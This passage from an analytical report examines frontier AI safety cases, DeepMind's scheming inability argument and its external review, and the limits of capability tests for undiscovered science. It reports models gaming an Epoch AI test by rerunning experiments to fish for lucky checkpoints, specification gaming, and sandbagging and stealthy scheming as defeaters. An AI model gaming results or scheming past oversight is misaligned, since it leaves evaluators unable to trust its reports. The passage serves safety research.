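AI systems also can't be ranked on a single scale of skill. The mathematics that models used to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis has little in common with a capture-the-flag exercise. A system could fail every hacking test and still find a mathematical weakness in a cipher, so a safety case that tested only the easiest hacking tasks would miss that skill.

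The premise would still hold after many discoveries. If researchers find a new type of software flaw that only a leading expert can exploit, the easiest route to harm stays the same. A developer therefore needs to reassess the premise only when a discovery makes harm easier than the easiest tested task, or makes it depend on a skill that the tests didn't measure. The research reviews that Goemans and colleagues include under monitoring could identify such discoveries once someone publishes them, but would miss one that the system had made for a user who kept it private.

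### Seven parts at 99.3 per cent

The argument that a developer can detect a novel attack and shut down within seven days has seven parts. There is one piece of evidence for each of the three stages, an assumption linking each piece of evidence to its claim, and an assumption that the stages follow one another without delay. All seven have to hold. If they are independent, the confidence in the whole argument is the product

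P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇.

Barrett and colleagues start with invented values of between 60 and 90 per cent for each part, and the product comes to only 17 per cent. To reach 95 per cent with equal confidence in every part, a developer would need

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927,

or about 99.3 per cent each. The multiplication is right, since 0.993⁷ is 0.952.

Their second method adds up the doubts. The chance that at least one part fails can't exceed the sum of the chances that each part fails. If seven parts share a total doubt of 5 per cent equally, each can have about 0.71 per cent, which again means about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part.

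Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the second doesn't need it. Confidence of 99.3 per cent in each part is therefore always enough to give at least 95 per cent overall. Lower confidence in each could be enough if the parts tended to fail together, for instance because one budget cut would cripple all three stages. If they always failed together, 95 per cent in each would be enough.

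A complete safety case would have many more parts. If they are independent, the requirement becomes stricter as the number grows:

| Number of parts | Confidence needed in each for 95 per cent overall | Overall confidence if each part has 99.3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 20 | 99.7 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 50 | 99.9 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 100 | 99.95 per cent | 50 per cent |

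Under these methods, the calculated confidence will usually fall if a developer replaces one vague step with five explicit ones, although the system is no more dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments for this reason. A low result therefore shows that the argument can't support a demanding numerical target, but not that the system is unsafe. Even 95 per cent confidence that the developer can react within a week would leave a 5 per cent chance that it can't, which is a very large doubt if a successful attack could be catastrophic.

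Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to stand, using a panel of 50 experts simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini. The panel gave a 71 per cent chance that harm could outpace monitoring and a 67 per cent chance that developers' incentives would work against a shutdown. If these were independent, there would be only about a 10 per cent chance that neither would defeat the claim about novel attacks. The figures deserve little weight, because seven of the eight estimates fell between 62 and 73 per cent, which hardly distinguishes the defeaters, and 50 experts simulated by one model are likely to share its blind spots. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to weaken most of the defeaters.

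### Designing for safety before testing for it

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI safety cases begin too late. Developers build a system, test it, and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers also test their engines, but they get much of their confidence from the design. The York researchers want the safety case to start with development and continue until the developer retires the system. The developer would identify hazards, eliminate those it can, reduce the rest and record what remains. Someone responsible for the system would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

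Feakins and colleagues also find that AI researchers define hazards inconsistently. A developer may accidentally train a system to pursue the wrong goal, which safety researchers widely regard as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

Starting earlier would give developers more chances to notice dangerous consequences of known science, and cheaper ways to respond. In one of the York group's examples, a model learns about chemical and biological weapons from its training text. The developer can't remove all of that text, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds other safeguards. With undiscovered science, the developer has no text to remove, and the safeguards may miss a dangerous request.

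The York group's own example of a safety case doesn't solve the problem of completeness. Its top claim is that the system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact, and the argument covers two hazardous events: help with weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. The group presents the example as a basic illustration, so the short list is understandable.

Goemans and colleagues gave similar caveats about the cyber template, calling it a proof of concept that doesn't guarantee safety. They suggested using established methods of hazard analysis to support the list of major risks, and described uncertainty about completeness as "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. Their disagreement with the York group is therefore more about how much of the older engineering practice a developer needs before using the term "safety case" than about whether the gap exists.

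### An argument without a list of harms

Google DeepMind tried a different approach in a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Let H be severe harm from scheming, S the ability to act as stealthily as the best humans, and A basic situational awareness, meaning that the system understands what it is and how people are using and overseeing it. The argument is

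H requires both S and A; the model doesn't have both; therefore no H.

Because this argument doesn't rely on a list of harms, it covers methods of sabotage that nobody has imagined, provided every route to severe harm requires both abilities. But DeepMind has to show that this is true of every route, including undiscovered ones.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for flaws. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm, and that an AI system under similar oversight would therefore need exceptional stealth. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples behind this premise, and they offered two counterexamples:

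- In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.
- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The second example, Knight Capital, is weaker. DeepMind's case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. CrowdStrike's update meets the threshold, and one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that such harm can't happen. Both incidents were accidents, but they are still relevant to deliberate sabotage. If a disastrous change can get through ordinary checks when nobody is hiding it, a saboteur may not need exceptional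 stealth either.

The reviewers also found moderate support for the claim that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the two abilities in real use.

They then built three "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case is inadequate. One challenges the tests, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. Another is that a company's experience with human staff is a poor guide to overseeing AI systems, which work faster than employees, may produce more than people can check, and can all fail in the same way at once. The remaining one, which is close to the York group's complaint, is that testing the product isn't enough without evidence about how the company develops it and manages safety.

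DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft. According to the reviewers, the company thinks the defeaters that it identified itself are important, but expects its case to hold in the near future. A claim about the near future is easier to defend than a permanent one, but the reviewers point out that developers are working to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind argues are missing. One of these is situational awareness, which makes an AI product more useful.

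The review may be somewhat harsh, because it applies the standards for a deployment decision to what may have been an exploratory research exercise. The reviewers say they couldn't tell which it was. They also praise the clarity of DeepMind's argument and attribute its shortcomings to the state of the field.

### Strategies with no human analogue

Barrett and Bloomfield returned to DeepMind's argument with a different team in August 2026. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they imagine a robotics company that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The team tried to use DeepMind's safety case as one part of the robotics company's safety case, and recorded 18 defeaters.

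One defeater is that an AI system might use strategies unlike any that humans use. DeepMind had set its threshold at the stealth of the best humans, but a system well below that level might cause harm in a way no human would attempt. The team knew of no alternative threshold and left this defeater unresolved for the inability argument.

For the company's case as a whole, the team considered the defeater less serious because it had added controls. The robots would have hard physical limits that code written by the agent couldn't override. These limits work whether the bad code comes from a mistake, scheming or a strategy nobody can imagine. But they protect people only from the robots' physical actions, and a system that produces scientific findings has no comparable part to restrain.

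The imaginary company's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. "Unacceptable" means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team assigned half of this allowed probability to human malice, a quarter to scheming and a quarter to mistakes, leaving none for other causes. This division is sound only if the three categories cover every cause of harm. An agent could follow its instructions correctly and still cause harm through an unknown phenomenon, and it isn't obvious that this would count as a mistake.

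The case also includes the explicit claim that the company has identified all residual risks. The team recorded a defeater against this claim, which is that working with the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The team rated the defeater highly severe and judged that more evidence or better arguments couldn't remove it.

The list also proved incomplete in practice. When the team compared its work with British guidance on human insiders who harm their employers, it found routes it had missed, such as the agent influencing employees or helping an outsider get into the company's systems. These hazards were already familiar in another field, so they show the value of searching more widely.

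In the end, the team changed the company's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls and the evidence. It also concluded that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems. It cited the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent had shown in a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

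The 2025 study of confidence, the review of DeepMind's case and the August 2026 paper shouldn't count as three independent criticisms. Barrett was the lead author of all three, Bloomfield co-wrote two, and all three use the method Bloomfield and Rushby developed. The York group reached some of the same conclusions separately.

### What developers commit to cover

Most developers have published documents less detailed than DeepMind's safety case. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies issued safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

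Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks tended to cover only categories chosen in advance. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may search more thoroughly in practice than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues add that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Naming a few categories in a framework doesn't imply that there are no others. But a company that tests a model only in those categories and releases it because it passed is acting as if the list were complete.

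The risks covered vary among DeepMind's documents. The top claim of its scheming case is about severe harm in general, although the external reviewers concluded that the company meant only harm from misalignment. Its safety framework covers misuse, misalignment and the use of AI in machine-learning research. The reviewers note that this leaves out harm from misuse and misalignment combined, and that DeepMind's researchers have written elsewhere about further risks, such as mistakes and the interaction of many AI systems. Goemans and colleagues don't try to support the completeness claim at the top of their template, and expect developers to rely on governments and other third parties for that support.

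*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists systematically identifying events "with no historical precedent" as an unsolved problem. It adds that databases of past incidents are unrepresentative.

Developers could at least say how much risk from unlisted hazards they would tolerate. But Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. A company that hasn't set a limit on total risk can't work out how much of that limit remains for unlisted hazards.

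## Can capability evaluations show what science an AI system could do?

To argue that a model can't discover a new kind of attack, a developer needs a way to test whether it can. Most capability evaluations rely on an answer key, which nobody can write for a result that hasn't been found yet. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the testers hide a piece of text for the model to find, so they know at once whether it has succeeded.

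Testers have three ways to assess whether a model could make discoveries that no one has made yet. They can hide a recent discovery from the model and see whether it finds something as good. They can give it an open problem whose solution would be easy to check. Or they can ask experts to judge how close the model is to being dangerous, instead of testing it directly.

### Hiding a discovery from the model

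The research group Epoch AI tried hiding a discovery in 2026. As Owen and Bye explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the discovery was SDPO, a way of training AI models in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each of time on specialised chips, cut them off from the internet, and told them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. If the existing method scores b, SDPO scores h and the model's own method scores m, the model's share of the human gain is

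(m − b)/(h − b).

On a generous reading, Sol's method reached 35 per cent. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training times, Sol's share fell to 15 per cent. Even that 15 per cent seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would raise the score of a method that had little effect. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Epoch AI's researchers had to check every claim by hand, which makes a test like this slow to repeat for each new model.

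Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the research questions behind two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. The two groups of researchers who wrote the papers supplied the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing for experiments and full use of the internet. The same researchers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, which are both rejections.

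The agents did all the engineering without human help, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected them to get stuck in errors. Their first hypotheses also resembled the ones the researchers had started with. But they abandoned their best ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. When its own AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts, it added caveats instead of trying something else.

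These failures would give a developer only weak evidence that current models can't do original research. Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol attempted two of these tasks, including one of their own that Kirgis and colleagues repeated with it, and failed both. Even if the two tasks were a random sample of possible discoveries, two failures would rule out only a success rate above 78 per cent, because a model with that rate would still fail both tasks 5 per cent of the time.

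In both of the main runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents also left more than half of the model budget unspent. The software that connects a model to its task can affect the result as much as the model does. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a reasoning test on which GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when testers let it keep its private reasoning between moves and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. A developer that had used only the original software would have underestimated what the model could score by a factor of almost three.

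Another weakness is that both studies left the model to work alone. The agents lacked judgement about which experiments were convincing and when to start again. A competent scientist, including a malicious one, could supply that judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 on AI's contribution to research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration. So AI was apparently speeding up research a great deal, although Epoch AI had reported only weeks earlier that AI couldn't carry out a research project alone.

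### Contamination

A discovery that one generation of models hasn't seen can end up in the training data of the next. Testers call this contamination, and it makes a test of discovery partly a test of memory. While Epoch AI was finishing its write-up, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score, but it had rebuilt part of SDPO and had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO".

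Contamination also ruins ordinary tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using a popular programming test partly because of contamination (OpenAI, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

Contamination usually raises scores, so a developer trying to show inability is more likely to overestimate the model than underestimate it. Astra and Fable 5.1 both fell short of SDPO even though they had probably memorised parts of the paper, which suggests that they had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as having one. But a contaminated test can't show whether the model would have thought of the idea, so testers need a new secret for each generation of models. Old discoveries don't solve this. A model trained only on text from before 1938 could take the test that Fermi's team failed, but it would be far weaker than the model the developer wants to release, because most of the text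 used to train modern models is more recent.

Even a clear failure on an evaluation is weak evidence about what the next model can do. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on three models that were asked to beat the record time for training a small image-recognition network. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed. Claude Fable 5 succeeded, though the title indicates that it also excelled at exploiting loopholes in its instructions. A developer that had tested only the two older models would have been wrong to infer from their failures that the next model would fail too.

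### Problems that nobody has solved

Testers do not need an answer key if they can recognise a correct solution. Mathematics suits this approach well because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It also disclosed how many problems the model had tried, which was about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That gives a success rate of

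372/4,000 ≈ 9.3 per cent.

Reports of AI successes rarely include the number of attempts. When OpenAI released ten solutions earlier in the year, outsiders had to rely on gossip for that number. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on an unconfirmed report of about 500 attempts, which would be a 2 per cent success rate. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes for much the same reason.

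The 9.3 per cent figure counts partial progress as well as full solutions, and OpenAI chose the problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than a day because of errors. Three is a minimum, since mathematicians had barely begun reading the manuscripts, and the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 per cent of them came with code a computer could check. But even if a tenth of the 372 results were worthless, the rate would still be 8.4 per cent, so the figure depends much more on what counts as progress than on the errors.

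That rate was also measured at low effort. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of them used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

A model is usually said to have a capability if, roughly, it would succeed most of the time when it tried (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026, *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*). By that definition, OpenAI's model can't make progress on open problems, because its success rate was 9 per cent, even though it made progress 372 times. The definition works for a pilot or a surgeon, who has to succeed nearly every time, but a discovery has to be made only once before anyone can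 use it.

### How large would a negative test have to be?

If testers had given OpenAI's model only ten of these problems, chosen at random, it would have had about a 38 per cent chance of failing all ten. In that case, the testers might well have concluded that it couldn't do original mathematics.

If the model fails all n problems in a larger test, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n for its success rate on similar problems. The table applies that limit to 4,000 attempts.

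| Problems in the test, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Successes this allows in 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 per cent | 400 |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 40 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 4 |
| 12,000 | 0.025 per cent | 1 |

A model as good as OpenAI's would solve none of the problems on a 30-problem test about one time in 20. A developer could then report a negative result for a model that was about to make progress on hundreds of open problems.

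In general, if users will make m attempts after release, the limit on the expected number of successes is

3m/n,

which is the collider reviewers' n/N at 95 per cent confidence, with the test in the place of nature's collisions. To keep the limit below one, the test has to include more than three times as many problems as users will ever pose. A popular model receives millions of requests, so no developer could run such a test. Most discoveries are harmless, of course, and the developer could multiply the limit by the fraction that are dangerous. But nobody has measured that fraction, and past discoveries are a poor guide to it if the model is good at different kinds of science from people.

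### What 10,000 agents can find

The table also assumes that users try no harder than the testers did. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down and produce infinite speeds. The computer-checked proof shows that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent.

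OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* links the October results to the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes solution. So the same model, or a closely related one, spent about three hours on a typical October result and up to 880,000 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution. These figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a test that gave the model one prompt per problem would almost certainly have missed what it could do with 10,000 agents.

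The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence of what agents can find without a hint from a human. It would still be evidence of what they can do with a hint, which a malicious expert could also provide.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that no theory predicts which breakthroughs 100,000 agents could make on a supercomputer, and that the only way to find out is to try. They want the United States to try this on a large scale because other countries may be searching too.

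### Does mathematics predict laboratory science?

Generous and colleagues also explain why so much effort can be worthwhile. They estimate that a small team of experts might spend a million dollars to produce one long-shot idea for factoring large numbers. An AI system can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. The AI system can therefore be expected to produce more working ideas per dollar, even if each of its ideas is a million times less likely to work.

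This depends on cheap checking. If each idea has a chance p of working and costs c to generate and check, the average cost of a success is

c/p.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of a model's ideas succeeds. At 30 cents an idea, a success costs $3,000 on average. If checking each idea takes a $10,000 laboratory experiment, a success costs $100 million, and the experiments may also take years. A model that is excellent at mathematics might therefore discover much less in chemistry or biology, even if its ideas there are just as good.

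Laboratory results are also harder to trust. Fable 5 and Sol could raise their scores in Epoch AI's test by rerunning an experiment until they got lucky, and no amount of luck will get a false proof past a sound proof checker. In this respect machine learning is closer to biology than to mathematics, and the models did far worse at it than OpenAI's model did at mathematics. (The comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI's model was an unreleased one that Epoch AI didn't test.)

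Other evidence suggests that the gap is closing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a simulated physics experiment in his newsletter. An agent receives a sample of unknown material, a program that simulates how heat moves through it and the results of one heating experiment, and it can design four more experiments. It must work out the sample's properties and predict a measurement it isn't allowed to make. In some versions, the program leaves out part of the physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. In those versions, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, and the Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting.

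It is useful to test whether an agent can notice that the accepted model is wrong, because Fermi's team needed that skill in 1934. But the testers chose the missing physics from effects they already understood, so an agent could pass by working through a list of textbook complications. Such a list would not have helped Fermi's team, because fission was not yet in any textbook.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a stronger example from real science. Generous and colleagues note that accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have reached AlphaFold's accuracy in the 2070s. AlphaFold could learn from the many protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, so most of the expensive checking was already done.

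Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence about mathematical hazards, such as a new way to break a cipher, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports this conclusion. Mathematical success is reasonable evidence about fields with good simulators or large amounts of data. For hazards that people can discover only through laboratory experiments, it mainly shows that a shortage of ideas may no longer protect people.

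### Thresholds for novel weapons

Developers can't directly test for the worst hazards. If a model passed a test of whether it could help invent a new biological weapon, the test would have produced one. Instead, they define a threshold in words, collect indirect evidence and ask experts whether the model has crossed it.

Anthropic has a lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold, so for existing weapons Anthropic can no longer use an inability argument and has to rely on safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance.

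OpenAI makes a similar division. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it can help people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has no separate level for new kinds of threat. A model reaches its threshold if it can help people with low or medium resources in a way that would add severe expected harm in "reference scenarios".

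DeepMind's wording has the advantage of focusing on harm, so a known weapon in more hands counts as much as a new one. But somebody has to write the reference scenarios beforehand, which again requires the claim that they are complete. OpenAI and Anthropic do name the hazard that no scenario covers. Neither company's wording makes that hazard measurable, because "novel" means only that a threat isn't already known, and experts can't list the steps towards something they can't describe.

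### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test experimentally how much AI helps people with known biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to attempt standard tasks in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

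The trial is much better evidence than a written exam, since it includes spilled samples and misread instructions. But only about nine people finished the core tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6, so they can't rule out that AI help more than doubled a novice's chances on a typical task. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the trial can't support a claim about Mythos 5.2.

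Even a much larger trial with current models would measure a different quantity from the one in the novel-weapon thresholds. It would estimate

P(success | novice with AI) − P(success | novice without AI)

for tasks that experts can already do. The science stays fixed, and the trial measures how well AI passes it on to beginners. For a novel threat, the best experts in the world currently have no chance of success either, and the question is whether AI could change that.

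How much a model helps novices doesn't limit how much it could help experts make discoveries, or vice versa. A model that could teach laboratory technique perfectly might never have an original idea. Another might be useless to beginners, who may fail because their hands are unsteady, but still give a specialist the one missing part, as Cas9 did for people who had read Burt's paper on gene drives.

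### A jump seven months ahead of the trend

Since no direct test exists, a developer might extrapolate from how fast models have improved on related tasks and argue that the dangerous level is still some way off. Events in 2026 provided a natural test of this method.

That April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

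A safety case with a six-month buffer would have failed here, and one with a full year would have held. But seven months isn't a natural constant. The time by which a jump beats the trend is

size of the jump ÷ speed of the trend,

so a jump looks small wherever progress was already fast. Progress on the hardest proteins had been running at about 0.8 percentage points a year, and AlphaFold came roughly half a century ahead of schedule. Both examples are well known because they were surprising, so they don't show how often jumps occur. They do show that a buffer taken from one field can be far too short in another. Mythos Preview also jumped further in exploiting flaws than it clearly did in finding them, so a developer that tracked only one of two closely related skills could have missed the change in the other.

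Anthropic's tests caught this jump before general release, which partly answers Mowshowitz. But hacking is a favourable case, because testers can set up real software in a sealed system and watch whether a model breaks in. Without an equivalent test for novel biological weapons, a similar jump there might not show up clearly on any test, and experts would have to infer it from a model's general ability in biology.

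Other negative results from 2026 were also soon out of date. Early in the year, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88 per cent for Fable 5, on a revised version of the test. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Ou has since found, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that newer models learn from practice almost as well as people do.

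Progress also seems to have sped up. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A buffer that would have covered 12 months of progress at the old rate now covers about six, or between four and nine on METR's range. AISI's *Technical primer* warns that such acceleration could outpace developers' ability to measure what their models can do. Careful tests are slow. Experts took days to grade one paper in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and by the time a test is finished, its results may apply to an older model.

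### How far does a negative result reach?

Suppose a developer gives a new model 300 open problems in a relevant field, spends up to $1,000 on each, and the model solves none. By the rule of three, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that this model, with the same tools and budget, would solve no more than about 1 per cent of similar problems. That claim may not hold if any one of the model, the tools, the budget or the type of problem changes.

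The claim is about one model, so it no longer holds once the developer trains another. It can fail sooner if someone improves the tools around the model. A change of software nearly tripled Sol's reasoning score. A developer could add a margin for better tools, but on METR's figures it should expect that margin to last months rather than years, and it should repeat the test whenever a major new tool appears.

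The $1,000 limit is a claim about other people's budgets as well as the developer's. While the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can watch for customers who set thousands of agents to work on one problem, and hold each customer to roughly the effort it tested. It can't do that once people can download the model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best downloadable models score about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. So even if a developer enforces its limit perfectly, someone else may be able to run a similar model without a limit within about half a year.

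The claim also covers only problems like the 300 in the test, which somebody had to think of. Those are a fair sample of dangers that people can already state as problems but can't yet solve, such as finding a faster way to factor numbers, but they don't sample wholly new phenomena at all. In 1934 nobody could have put fission on a list of open problems, even though Fermi's team had just produced it.

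## What can a safety case responsibly claim about undiscovered science?

Nobody can test a model on a phenomenon that nobody has thought of, so more testing can't support the claim, in the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues, that a system poses no risk of novel attacks. A developer can still defend a weaker claim, and one way to find it is to start with the indefensible claim and correct its faults one at a time.

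### Repairing the claim

Buhl and colleagues ask developers to describe the model, its safeguards and who will have access to it, and to list the later changes that would require a new safety case. "This system poses no risk of novel attacks" is too vague because it doesn't specify the system, its users or what an attack would damage. Developers may also have to write cases for particular applications, Buhl and colleagues add, because a general release lets people use a model for almost anything. For example, a developer could limit its case to one model that runs only on its own computers, with each customer limited to $1,000 of computing per problem, the same amount used in its tests. It could also limit the case to one harm, the theft of money through broken bank encryption.

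This narrower claim still depends on science that could change, so the developer states the scientific assumptions behind it. One might be that nobody can quickly factor the large numbers that some encryption relies on. Each assumption has to be specific enough for someone to notice if it fails, and a named person has to watch for that. "The system is safe unless somebody discovers something dangerous" is not useful, because it applies to any system that is safe today.

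The claim also needs an expiry condition. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the case lapses once better tools have improved the model by more than a year's expected progress, or the developer has added more than 10 per cent to the original training computation. Google DeepMind has used a looser rule. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any models it builds before the next regular tests will stay below the danger level.

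How long that assumption holds depends on the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. A margin that used to last a year now lasts about seven weeks by that measure, or six months by METR's broader estimate of progress. Because these estimates differ so much, a safety case should expire on a fixed date or at a measured level of capability, whichever comes first.

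DeepMind's reviewers also want a safety case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a safeguard that is supposed to make a model refuse harmful requests at a certain rate, which the developer can compare with the actual rate after release. A developer can choose signals for scientific assumptions in the same way:

- Someone credibly reports a much faster factoring method, even one too slow to use.
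- A customer makes unexplained progress on such a method with the model's help.
- The monitoring itself stops working for more than a day.

Finally, the developer has to show that it can respond. Buhl and colleagues list simulation exercises among the kinds of evidence a case can use. The developer could hand its staff and several banks an invented paper announcing a fast factoring method, without warning, and time what they do. The repaired claim might then read:

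> Until 30 June 2027, nobody using this model on our computers within the $1,000 limit will be able to steal money by breaking bank encryption. Our tests assume that nobody can quickly factor large numbers. If that changes, the banks can switch to replacement encryption within 16 days, as they did in our last rehearsal. We will withdraw this claim if we retrain the model or if any of the listed signals appears.

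This claim says nothing about how likely the discovery is. If a timely response always prevents the harm, the total risk has two parts:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | the assumptions hold) + P(an assumption fails and the response is late).

Capability evaluations provide evidence about the first term. The second depends on time.

### How much time is there?

A response is timely if

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < discovery-to-capability gap.

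Detection includes noticing the discovery and working out what it makes possible. Time is counted from the discovery, which improves on the cyber template, where the developer reacts only once a novel attack has begun. The table applies the condition to two imaginary hazards, with invented times.

| | Needs new factories | Needs only software |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the discovery | 12 months | 7 days |
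| Work out its consequence | 6 months | 2 days |
| Decide what to do | 6 months | 2 days |
| Respond | 24 months | 90 days |
| Total | 48 months | 101 days |
| Discovery-to-capability gap | 72 months | 21 days |
| Result | 24 months to spare | 80 days late |

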